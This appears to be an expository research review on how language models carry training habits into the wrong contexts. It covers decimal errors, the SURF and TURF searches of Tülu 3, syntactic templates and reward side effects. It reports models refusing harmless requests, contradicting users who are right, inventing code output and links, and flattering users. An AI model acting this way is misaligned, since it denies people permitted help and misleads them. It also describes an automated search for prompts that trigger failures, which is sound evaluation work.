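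*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) checked Transluce's descriptions for a thousand neurons in one layer of this model. One measure, purity, is high if only the described concept activates the neuron strongly. Many descriptions had low purity despite a high score from the simulator. Purity was lower than average among the tenth of neurons with the best simulator scores.

An earlier audit had found similar problems in the method that Transluce built on. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4-written descriptions had very high scores. The neurons activated on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the phrases that activated them fitted the descriptions. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" did not activate on a mention of Thursday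 but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts to test whether the described concept influenced the model's answer through these neurons, and found no evidence that it did.

Scores can miss such errors because most of the errors are rare in ordinary text. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If none of the passages used for scoring contains "2001", the description can get a perfect score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many common scores don't change even after massive changes to the labels marking where a concept occurs.

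A neuron can also have several real meanings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a neuron *polysemantic* if unrelated concepts activate it strongly and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on each of them. Superposition is one cause, but Shi and colleagues warn that it is not the only one. Two features can be perpendicular, and so not interfere, but lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both. A verse neuron's activity on a decimal therefore does not show that the verse and decimal features overlap.

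### Other explanations for the improvement

The 21-point gain is evidence that the neurons affect the answer, whatever their labels. But if researchers pick neurons because they push towards a wrong answer, silencing them should help even if they have nothing to do with scripture. A better test would compare this gain with the gain from silencing an equal number of neurons that push just as hard but have other descriptions. If the gains are similar, the connection to Bible verses doesn't explain the improvement.

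On pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, where the two rules conflict, the shorter number is always the right answer, so an ablation that only made the model prefer shorter numbers would appear to fix the error. Testing pairs such as 9.8 and 9.95 would reveal this preference, because the longer number is bigger under both rules.

Software version numbers are a strong alternative to Bible verses as the source of the habit. They are very common in code and technical writing, and they nearly always use a full stop, whereas English Bibles usually put a colon between chapter and verse. A neuron that responds to numbered items in general could have learned most of its behaviour from software and still have a verse reference among the passages that activate it most strongly. Silencing neurons described as responding to versions, and comparing the gain with that from silencing verse neurons, would help to settle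 this.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) gives reason to doubt that a single general rule explains Llama's error. Sandoval tested Llama 3.1 8B on five pairs of numbers, each in two prompt layouts. The model got 9.8 against 9.11 wrong in one layout and right in the other. It got 8.7 against 8.12, 7.9 against 7.85 and 3.4 against 3.25 right in both. A model that consistently treated decimals as verses would get all of these wrong, since 8:12 is as ordinary a verse reference as 9:11. 9.11 may be special because it is also written for September 11. The only other pair the model got wrong was 10.9 against 10.11, which are both versions of Apple's Mac operating system.

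Sandoval also corrected the answer by copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the layout that worked into the one that failed. Copying in the other direction produced the error. Adjusting eight neurons that seemed more active in the failing layout did not help. If this is right, the wrong answer depends on the output of the attention heads as well as on the neurons Transluce silenced.

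However, the study has serious flaws. Its main text and appendix contradict each other about which layout works. It reports an 85% error rate for a model that it ran ten times, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. Most of its large trial counts come from repeating the same prompt with the randomness turned off. The results for the five pairs are easy to check and worth replicating, but they are weak evidence so far.

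Another explanation, which doesn't depend on genre, is tokenization. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The model then compares the last tokens and takes 9.11 to be larger because 11 is more than 9. This may contribute to the error in Llama, but it can't explain every case. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B writes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8, even though its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and the model never received "11" as one token.

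Qwen's written reasoning doesn't mention verses, dates or versions, but it follows the rule they have in common. Models most likely learn this rule from many kinds of numbered items and sometimes apply it to decimals. That would still be a misfire, though of a habit learned from a wider range of text than scripture. It would be a fairly clear misfire, because the question asks which number is "bigger". People ask that about decimals but hardly ever about verses, so the word is strong evidence that the numbers are decimals.

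### How newer models do

Small models still had trouble with related comparisons in 2026. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested pairs of numbers in different notations, such as ordinary digits and scientific notation. Several open models chose the larger number only 50–70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, got 94%.

A simple classifier that read the open models' hidden states compared numbers much more accurately than the models did in their answers. The models had evidently computed much of the comparison but failed to use it. A competing habit that overrides the right result late in the computation would explain this, but so would difficulty putting the result into words. Training that also improved the numerical information in the hidden states made most of the models' answers more accurate.

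*Numeracy in Large Language Models* still listed the decimal error as a common failure in August 2026. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic test of whether the newest leading models can tell which of 9.8 and 9.11 is larger. They very probably can, but the question is so famous that a model could have learned the answer from discussions of the mistake. Less familiar pairs, including some that look like dates or software versions, would be a better test.

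## Formal wording, LaTeX and question formats that switch a chat model's behaviour

Nobody has traced the miscounted lines or the misjudged decimals to the training text that caused them. Pretraining datasets are enormous and mostly secret. Post-training data is much smaller, and the research institute Ai2 has released all of it for Tülu 3, a chat model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Researchers can therefore search that data for the examples behind an odd answer.

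Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, did this for Tülu 3. They also searched for similar behaviour in commercial models, whose data they could not inspect. One of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

### How separate training sets create cues

Developers assemble post-training data from many sets, which Murray and colleagues call chunks. Each set has a purpose, such as teaching the model to write code, refuse dangerous requests or correct false claims. Each also has an incidental style, often because its prompts come from a single source or template, and developers may never notice it. Both the purpose and the style are regularities that help the model predict the answers.

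Tülu 3's post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the answers in about 940,000 example conversations. The formula for an ideal reader of genres carries over if training sets take the place of genres:

p(behaviour | cue) = Σ_s p(behaviour | s) · p(s | cue)

Here s ranges over the training sets. Suppose 90% of the prompts containing a certain phrase come from a coding set, every answer in that set contains code, and no answer in the other sets does. An ideal predictor given only the phrase would assign a 90% probability to code.

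This makes the Tülu cases different from the diff marker, which an ideal reader would almost ignore in clear prose. In post-training data, a cue may occur in only one set. Even an ideal predictor might then follow the cue elsewhere, because no example shows what to do with it there. Murray and colleagues similarly say that post-training data demonstrates a behaviour but rarely specifies where it should stop.

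### Searching for misplaced behaviour

The search tool, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), only needs to send prompts to a model and read the answers. The user writes a rubric that describes a behaviour and says where it is out of place, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF builds its prompts from *attributes*, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took their attributes from the prompts in Tülu 3's supervised data. The search then repeats four steps:

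1. SURF draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them.
2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. Scores above 70 indicate a clear failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and makes their attributes more likely in the next round.

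The weight of an attribute a is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it:

w(a) = Σ_j s_j · 1[a ∈ A_j]

Here s_j is the score of prompt j, A_j is its set of attributes, and the last factor is 1 if a is in A_j and 0 if not. Suppose the kept prompts have scores of 90, 80 and 40. An attribute found only in the first two has a weight of 170, and one found only in the third has a weight of 40, so SURF will draw the former about four times as often.

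A run lasts up to about 20 rounds. Runs tend to settle on different kinds of prompt, so Murray and colleagues typically did 15 in parallel. One of the resulting questions was about Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law. The model called the article "a fabricated jailbreak attempt", and its answer scored 91 on the rubric for misplaced contradiction.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) works backwards from a bad answer. First, a language model describes every prompt and every answer in the training data with ten attributes each. Another model turns these attributes into vectors, so that similar ones lie close together, and an algorithm groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. "Informal tone" and "casual register", for example, end up in the same cluster.

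One judge then lists ten attributes of the bad answer without seeing the rubric, and a second judge picks the three most responsible for the violation. Murray and colleagues split the job because a single judge who knew the rubric tended to write attributes like "didn't follow instructions", which don't describe what the answer contains. For each of the three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer attributes from the training data and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs in the paired prompts. The suspected trigger is the failing prompt's attribute whose cluster has the highest count.

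In one test, a user asked a model to explain mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model gave a long answer with code. The cluster for prompts that mention a programming concept had 847 hits out of 1,000, and the cluster for prompts in Korean had 3.

These counts need a baseline, which TURF does not use. If 0.3% of all training prompts were in Korean, 3 hits would be the number expected by chance. Similarly, a very common attribute can get a high count even if it is unrelated to the behaviour. A high count is a good reason to investigate an attribute, but showing that it causes the behaviour takes other evidence.

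### The cues in Tülu 3

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal language. TURF linked this to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with 831 hits. A word count supports the link, since "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu's data, 85% of them in a single coding set, CodeAlpaca.

Given the word alone, the odds are about 17 to 3 that a prompt comes from the coding set. For an ideal reader, a few ordinary words that suggest another source would outweigh this evidence. But formal wording usually runs through a whole prompt, so the evidence from several such words may add up. This is the Tülu trace closest to the definition of a misfire, because code is the right answer in the coding set and people use formal words elsewhere for reasons unrelated to programming. However, Murray and colleagues don't report retraining Tülu without the coding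 set, so the evidence for this cause is still a correlation.

They tested one cue in mathematics, LaTeX, more directly. LaTeX is a typesetting language in which, for example, dollar signs enclose a formula. The NuminaMath dataset accounts for 6.8% of Tülu's supervised data. LaTeX appears in 23% of its prompts but in only 0.07% of prompts in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of its answers use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu sometimes writes such code when it answers a user, but it can't run Python, so it invents the output.

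Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from another collection, MetaMathQA. Use of SymPy rose by 50%, and accuracy fell because the invented output was often wrong. Since only the notation changed, this is much better evidence that the cue affects the answer than a hit count is.

A misfire, by definition, is behaviour that is right for the kind of text it was learned from, and it is less clear that this behaviour qualifies. SymPy code made sense for whoever wrote the training answers, since they presumably had Python at hand. Tülu makes up the code's output, which is wrong even on a genuine NuminaMath problem. LaTeX makes this mistake more frequent, but Tülu learned it from NuminaMath.

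The layout of a question can also act as a cue. Tülu's data includes tasks in which the model must extract information from a passage. These tasks contain phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:", and require answers such as "YES" or "No". Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logical reasoning questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench into this layout, without specifying a form of answer. Tülu used 70% fewer tokens on average and often answered in a single word. Its accuracy fell by 14%, presumably because it no longer worked through the problems in writing.

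Answers from Alibaba's Qwen2-7B to the same questions barely changed in length or accuracy, so the new layout hadn't made the questions harder for language models in general. Murray and colleagues attribute the drop to Tülu's data in particular, but Qwen2 also differs from Tülu in its pretraining. Another chat model built on Llama 3.1 would have been a better comparison.

Very small sets of training examples can also have an effect. Only 220 prompts in the data are about who made Tülu, yet the model sometimes claims that Ai2 also made other companies' models. Tülu refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, because several training examples contain refusals to give technical details of that phone. These refusals seem tied to a subject rather than a genre, since the phone's name appears in many kinds of text.

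Some of the odd behaviour comes from bad training data. One training example answers the question "How can I ignite passion for reading in my child?" with a short story about a boy named Alex, and many others are like it. Tülu learned to reply to some simple questions with fiction, and did so about 8% of the time on the examples that Murray and colleagues resampled. The behaviour was already wrong in the training set, so these replies are not misfires.

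### Changing the training data

Researchers can test whether particular examples cause a habit by changing the training data and retraining the model. Murray and colleagues started with a harmless habit. Tülu often ends its solution with "I hope it is correct" when a mathematics problem has two numbered parts, or parts labelled "Role A" and "Role B". The pattern occurs in more than 100,000 training examples, and 93% of the answers to prompts with two numbered parts contain the phrase.

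Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had already found this link by starting from the data. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into features, to label texts with thousands of features, then looked for unexpected pairs that occurred together. Two methods working in opposite directions found the same link, which is good evidence that it is real.

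Murray and colleagues then trained models on different numbers of these examples, with the phrase left in or taken out. When no example contained the phrase, the model never used it, so the habit did not come from pretraining. When only some examples contained it, how often the model used it changed with the balance of examples. This is roughly what the formula for an ideal predictor implies.

The same approach worked on a more harmful habit. Tülu's training data includes CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts meant to teach the model to challenge users when it should. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answer corrects the mistake. After training, Tülu also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, even though he did.

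Murray and colleagues varied the number of false invention questions and added different numbers of true ones with proper answers. The model denied fewer true facts when there were fewer false questions or more true ones. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the fix kept the behaviour the developers wanted.

In another comparison, they left CoCoNot out of the rest of the data while again varying the number of false invention questions. This lowered the background rate at which the model denied true facts. It therefore seems that a few hundred examples tie the habit to a question format, while thousands of others make the model more likely to disagree in general.

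Removing training examples does not always remove a habit. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove broader habits that Olmo, another Ai2 model, acquires in supervised fine-tuning, such as using bold formatting and telling users "your feelings are valid". They scored the training examples with a range of attribution methods, removed the ones that seemed most responsible and retrained the model. For most of the behaviours, no method did better than removing examples at random.

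The difference probably depends on how widely a habit is spread through the data. Only a few hundred examples in Tülu's data deny that somebody invented something, whereas bold text may occur in answers of every kind, so a model can still learn it from the examples left after filtering. This explanation is incomplete, because filtering also worked on a rather broad habit in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. An earlier Olmo model had begun to comply with certain harmful requests after further training, and removing the examples Goodfire had identified made this much less common.

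### What later training does to the habits

After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other, and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Ai2 released the version of the model from the end of each stage, so Murray and colleagues could follow a habit through the whole process. They measured how much more often a behaviour occurred when they added its cue to a set of prompts.

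These habits included giving very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, and leaving out introductions such as "Sure, here is the code" when a prompt contained the exact words "Write a Python function". Some habits grew stronger in the later stages and others weakened, and Murray and colleagues found no way to predict which. In general the habits did not disappear. The link between LaTeX and SymPy persisted even through reinforcement learning on mathematics, which is surprising because that stage rewards correct answers. Perhaps the invented output was right often enough to earn some reward.

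The problem also persisted in larger models. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same supervised data. All three clearly followed the cues on the three habits compared, though the smallest did so most consistently.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) had more success predicting the effects of DPO. They studied Dolci, an open post-training dataset from the team behind Olmo, and used a sparse autoencoder to group prompts with similar features. For each group, they measured which features were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and compared this difference with that in the rest of the data. For instance, if preferred answers to physics questions flatter the user unusually often, the model should learn to flatter people who ask about physics.

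The predictions accounted for 58% of the variation in how Llama 3.1 8B's answers changed after it was trained on the data. This is a good result for such narrow habits, since the groups of prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data. Predictions based on the topic of the answers, which apply to larger parts of the dataset, accounted for 90%.

DPO strengthened four unwanted habits that the method had found. The model flattered users more in physics, wrote more questionable fan fiction, recognised more benchmark questions, and added more links, almost all of them made up, to its answers on sensitive subjects. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of preventing each habit during training. The best one for each habit reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

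The fan fiction case suggests one reason. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching examples from the preference data, DPO still strengthened the habit somewhat. They then found many more similar examples in the supervised data used before DPO. They suspect that the model had already picked up the habit from that data, and that related examples left in the preference data were enough to strengthen it.

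*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) suggests that a model's readiness to follow cues may also predate post-training. The paper covers cues to the answer itself, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B", which can make a model drop a correct answer. Most of the pretrained models tested already followed such cues in plain text. Training one on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make it follow them in chat as well. The final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect. This may not apply to cues such as LaTeX, because a user's opinion is a much more explicit hint.

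### Earlier messages and system prompts

Text before a question can weaken a habit. Murray and colleagues put example exchanges before questions about true inventions and measured how often Tülu denied them. Any added text reduced the rate, including unrelated exchanges and even exchanges in which the assistant rejected a false invention.

This result is odd because such examples should encourage more rejections. Murray and colleagues suggest that Tülu learned the format from short questions with nothing before them, so a longer conversation no longer resembles the training examples. If so, the question's position at the start of a conversation is part of the cue.

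Commercial models usually receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. When Murray and colleagues repeated their tests with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the failures became much less common but did not disappear. The instructions may have helped directly, or simply adding text may have been enough, as it was for Tülu. Testing with unrelated text of the same length would be a useful control.

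### Results for commercial models

Murray and colleagues ran SURF on six commercial models and on Tülu 3, with rubrics for five misplaced behaviours:

- *Refusal* means declining a harmless request.
- *Analysis* means working on a task while ignoring other needs, such as the user's distress.
- *Rebuttal* means contradicting a user without good reason.
- *Code* means code that the user did not need.
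- *Mathematics* means mathematical reasoning that was not relevant.

The table gives the percentage of 75 prompts from each search that led to a violation.

| Model | Refusal | Analysis | Rebuttal | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 12 | 52 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 91 | 39 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 39 | 9 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 63 | 23 | 0 | 4 |
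| Gemini 3 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 60 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 100 | 85 | 47 | 13 |

These percentages describe 75 of the highest-scoring prompts from a search that, at the typical settings, produces 54,000 over ten rounds in 15 parallel runs, so they don't measure error rates in ordinary use. A refusal rate of 100% means that the search found 75 harmless prompts that the model refused, but the model might still refuse very few of the harmless requests that people actually send.

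The comparison between models is also rough. SURF built all of its prompts from attributes of Tülu's training data, which may have made Tülu's failures easier to find. A zero doesn't show that a behaviour is absent. GPT-5.1 has a zero for code, yet Murray and colleagues present an example of it answering with unnecessary code. The prompt listed things to do in different weather, such as going for a walk if it is sunny, and the model turned the list into a Python program.

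Many of the failures persisted when the prompts were reworded. Murray and colleagues took the 45 best prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except in the searches on mathematics, the models generally still failed tens of percent of the time, only slightly less often than with the original wording.

A user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room while the son's friend was crying. The model treated the message as a riddle and answered that the son was a donkey. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with a routine programming task, apparently because the function names contained "invoice" and "voucher".

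These answers look like habits carried over from another kind of text, but nobody outside the companies can trace them to training examples. It is easy to imagine training data that would explain almost any odd answer, such as a set of similarly styled riddles for the donkey example, so the commercial results are much weaker evidence about causes than the Tülu results.

Haiku's errors on simple sums show that it can be hard to guess, from outside the model, which cue changes its behaviour. Murray and colleagues asked about many pairs of small numbers in the form "Is 5+8=13?". Haiku said most of the correct sums were wrong, but tended to accept them when the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake less consistently. Even ordinary questions can therefore trigger the failure.

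They also asked Haiku whether 2+5=7 in 60 ways, 20 times each. For 33 versions the model answered "No" every time, though "No" is the right answer to one of these, "Is 2+5≠7?". For 16 versions it never answered "No". It always answered "No" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Putting brackets around 2+5 also removed the error. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wording. This is a guess, but the error might come from training to challenge false claims, as it did in Tülu.

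### Tests on later models

SURF's code is public, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a run on later Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok models. The closest work is *WeirdChat*, in which Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) looked for single prompts that trigger unexpected behaviour in six newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and two Qwen3.6 models. Some of their searches generated and tested large numbers of prompts, and others used the model's internals to improve a prompt step by step.

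They found more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and published over 175,000 annotated conversations. Some behaviours occurred in 1% of answers to a given kind of prompt and others in nearly all. The patterns range from making up a user's name to giving dangerous advice, so not all of them are misfires.

One pattern does resemble the Tülu cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. The prompt contained no Russian, but it had an unusual layout, with bullet points inside tags labelled "scenario" and "task". A Russian training set may have used a similar layout. Chowdhury and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and nobody seems to have tested whether the model answers in English without the tags.

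OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) uses internal data to trace how ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. The word "goblin" became 175% more frequent after the release of GPT-5.1. After a further rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that the creatures were especially common when users had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

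The cause was a reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI applied it only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of the creatures became more common in answers with those instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them.

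This is almost the reverse of Tülu's problem with LaTeX, where a behaviour depended on a cue that should not have mattered. Here, the behaviour appeared even without the instructions that were supposed to control it. Reusing the models' own answers as training data may have spread the habit further, since OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. That model had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did without that setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its programming tool.

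## Sentence patterns that stand in for subject matter

Most of the cues that Murray and colleagues traced in Tülu 3 were words, symbols or layouts, which a text search can find. Grammatical structure could also be a cue, but it would be harder to notice because two sentences can share a structure without sharing a word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested whether language models use sentence structure as a sign of subject matter. In its best-known example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

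### Syntactic templates

A *syntactic template* is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a body of text. Both questions about Paris consist of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) describes a way to find templates. A program labels each word with its part of speech, then counts the sequences of four to eight labels that occur at least a chosen number of times.

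The order of parts of speech is only a rough measure of a sentence's structure. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) points out that two sentences with the same parts of speech in the same order can still differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words modify the verb, whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot" they modify the noun before them. Such ambiguity seems to be uncommon, at least in the templates used in that paper.

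Shaib and colleagues wrote five kinds of test prompt:

1. An *exact* prompt uses the wording from training, such as "Where is Paris located?"
2. A *synonym* prompt keeps the structure and the meaning, as in "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
3. An *antonym* prompt keeps the structure but changes the meaning, as in "Where is Paris undefined?"
4. A *disfluent* prompt fills the structure with random words, as in "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
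5. A *paraphrase* keeps the meaning but changes the structure, as in "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

A model that understands the question should answer "France" to the exact prompt, the synonym prompt and the paraphrase, while one that relies on structure should answer "France" to the first four prompts and may fail on the paraphrase.

### An experiment with one template per relation

To control what the models learned, Shaib and colleagues built training data from facts in Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object by a relation, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a creative work. They gave each relation its own template. The dataset had 21,606 examples, with 10,225 subjects and 17 relations, covering places, people, organisations and creative works.

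They deliberately kept the wording neutral. The prompt for countries, for example, was the name of a place followed by "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply the country. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models from Ai2, on this data. They also tested the models on what they call cross-domain prompts, which put a subject into the template of a different relation.

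The table shows how often the smallest and largest models, with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, gave the expected object.

| Kind of prompt | 1B, own template | 1B, another relation's | 13B, own template | 13B, another relation's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonym | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonym | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
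| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

The 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results, as did versions of all three models that had not been post-trained before the experiment. The models had learned to associate something about each prompt with its relation, and neither size nor earlier post-training prevented this.

It is less clear that the cross-domain answers are mistakes. The prompt's neutral wording doesn't specify which relation the user is asking about. In training, the main clues to the relation were the template and the kind of thing the subject was, so even an ideal reader would have used the template.

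Some of the wrong answers that Shaib and colleagues print look like sensible inferences of this kind. When they put Catalonia into the template for what kind of thing a subject is, the model answered "province", but they expected "Spain". When they put the United Kingdom into the template for countries, the model answered "England", but they expected "London". Neither answer is quite right, but each is the kind of answer that went with the template in training. The right answers to these prompts are hard to determine, so the model's answers are not clear misfires.

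*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) provides a clearer case, because its questions have definite answers. A small model that learned from a single template about a lake scored almost 100% on three new templates and 0% on two others, which were about the sea. The water is to the north when you stand on the south shore of a lake, but to the south when you stand on the south coast of an island. The model applied the lake rule to the sea and gave the opposite of the right answer. This fits the definition of a misfire well, though a template is much narrower than a genre.

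### Whether the cue is structure or wording

Shaib and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models rely on syntax. The strongest support for this is that antonym prompts scored about as well as synonym prompts. But some antonym prompts did not reverse the meaning. The one for countries reads "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking detachment roughly means having an association, so the two reversals cancel out. Other antonym prompts, such as one in which the subject "rarely connects to" the object, are better tests.

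The disfluent prompts are a bigger problem for this interpretation. They have the same sequence of parts of speech as the exact prompts, so a model relying on that sequence alone should have scored about 90% on them, but the scores were between 13% and 24%. The models scored much higher on the paraphrases, which change the structure. Accuracy on paraphrases also fell when they came from another relation, by 34 percentage points in the largest model, and a shared sentence structure can't explain that drop.

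Particular words may explain more of these results. The synonym prompt for countries keeps "to have a" from the exact prompt, and the antonym prompt keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with". The paraphrase keeps "a fundamental association". The disfluent prompt, "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under", keeps only "to". A model that had learned a loose pattern of common words and their positions would do well on the synonym and antonym prompts and badly on the disfluent one. This comparison covers the prompts for one relation, so it only suggests this explanation.

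Each template in the training data came with its own wording, so training did not require the models to separate structure from wording. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a LessWrong post, describes a language model that learned to distinguish code from prose using only Spanish code and English prose. When tested on English code and Spanish prose, it sorted them by language. Similarly, OLMo may have relied on wording because it was easier to learn than structure. Giving each template many wordings in training would help to test this.

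*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a study of how models learn new nouns, raises a similar question. In one condition, some nouns went with a texture, although most of the training data linked nouns to shapes. Models chose the right texture 98–100% of the time when the familiar sentence frame was present, but 14–24% of the time when they had the noun alone, which was worse than guessing. The models may have learned what kind of answer follows the frame and little about the noun. The low score could also mean that they defaulted to shapes without the frame.

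Even if OLMo did rely on structure, the experiment would show only that a model can learn such an association, not how common such associations are, because a sentence pattern in real text is rarely limited to one subject. People ask "Where is" about cities, restaurants and lost keys, for example.

### Memorised facts as a rival explanation

The answer to the nonsense question about Paris has a simpler possible explanation. OLMo 2 was pretrained on about 3 trillion tokens, in which Paris and France appeared together many times. When "Paris" is the only meaningful word in a question, the model may just produce the fact most closely associated with Paris.

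*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes a mechanism that could do this. It found attention heads that extract the same information about a subject whatever the prompt is about. For example, a head still extracted "basketball" when the prompt was about Michael Jordan's country. With a normal question, other parts of the network favour answers that fit the requested relation. A nonsense question has no clear relation, so the strongest fact about the subject could become the answer.

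Shaib and colleagues argue that a model that had only memorised pairs such as Paris and France would do well on all five kinds of prompt, whichever relation's template it received. Accuracy on exact prompts fell by about half in the cross-domain test, so memorised pairs can't be the whole explanation there. This argument doesn't work for the disfluent prompts, because all three models scored slightly higher on them with another relation's template than with the right one. When a model did answer one of these prompts correctly, the template doesn't seem to have helped, and a memorised fact is the more likely cause.

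A right answer is weak evidence of how a model found it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) notes that models can also complete facts correctly by using superficial cues, such as a person's name. One control for the Paris example would be to reorder the nonsense words so that their parts of speech no longer follow the template. If the model still answered "France", the template would not be responsible.

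### Tests on real instruction data

Shaib and colleagues next looked for the same problem in models they had not trained. They used FlanV2, a collection of tasks in which each dataset has a fixed set of prompt templates. Part of FlanV2 is in OLMo 2's post-training data. The task in one FlanV2 dataset, Sentiment140, is to classify a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. In another, E-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

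The researchers didn't know exactly which items and templates had occurred together in training, so they used the model's answers as a guide. If the model classified a tweet correctly in the first, second and fourth of five templates, they counted those three as in-domain for that tweet and the other two as cross-domain. They then rewrote all five templates with synonyms, antonyms and so on, and tested the model again.

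On Sentiment140, accuracy with synonym prompts fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both settings. Most models also did worse cross-domain on E-SNLI and two other datasets.

Edwards (2025) pointed out in *Syntax hacking*, an Ars Technica article, that this procedure may be circular. It sorts templates into those the model handles well and those it handles badly, then compares the two groups, and the model does better on the first. A template that confuses the model for any reason will probably still confuse it after a few words are replaced with synonyms, so a gap between the groups would appear even if the model had never linked a sentence pattern to a subject. Calling the second group "cross-domain" is misleading, because templates get that label when the model fails on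 them, whichever dataset they came from.

The samples also seem to have been very small. GPT-4o-mini's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140 were 100%, 50%, 25% and 88%, all multiples of one eighth after rounding. Its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth. GPT-4o's scores fit sixteenths and fourteenths in the same way. If these denominators are the numbers of prompts, the fall from 100% to 44% is the difference between eight out of eight and four out of nine.

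Some results don't follow the expected pattern. On in-domain E-SNLI prompts, GPT-4o scored 44% with synonyms but 89% with random words, which neither understanding nor syntax seems to explain. The scoring may partly explain the gap, because the researchers searched each answer for the correct label, and a model may mention more than one label when it discusses a confusing question.

Llama 4 Maverick scored almost the same in-domain and cross-domain on E-SNLI, including on disfluent prompts (60% and 56%). Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorised the items. But a capable model can often guess the task from two sentences and a list of options, however odd the instruction is.

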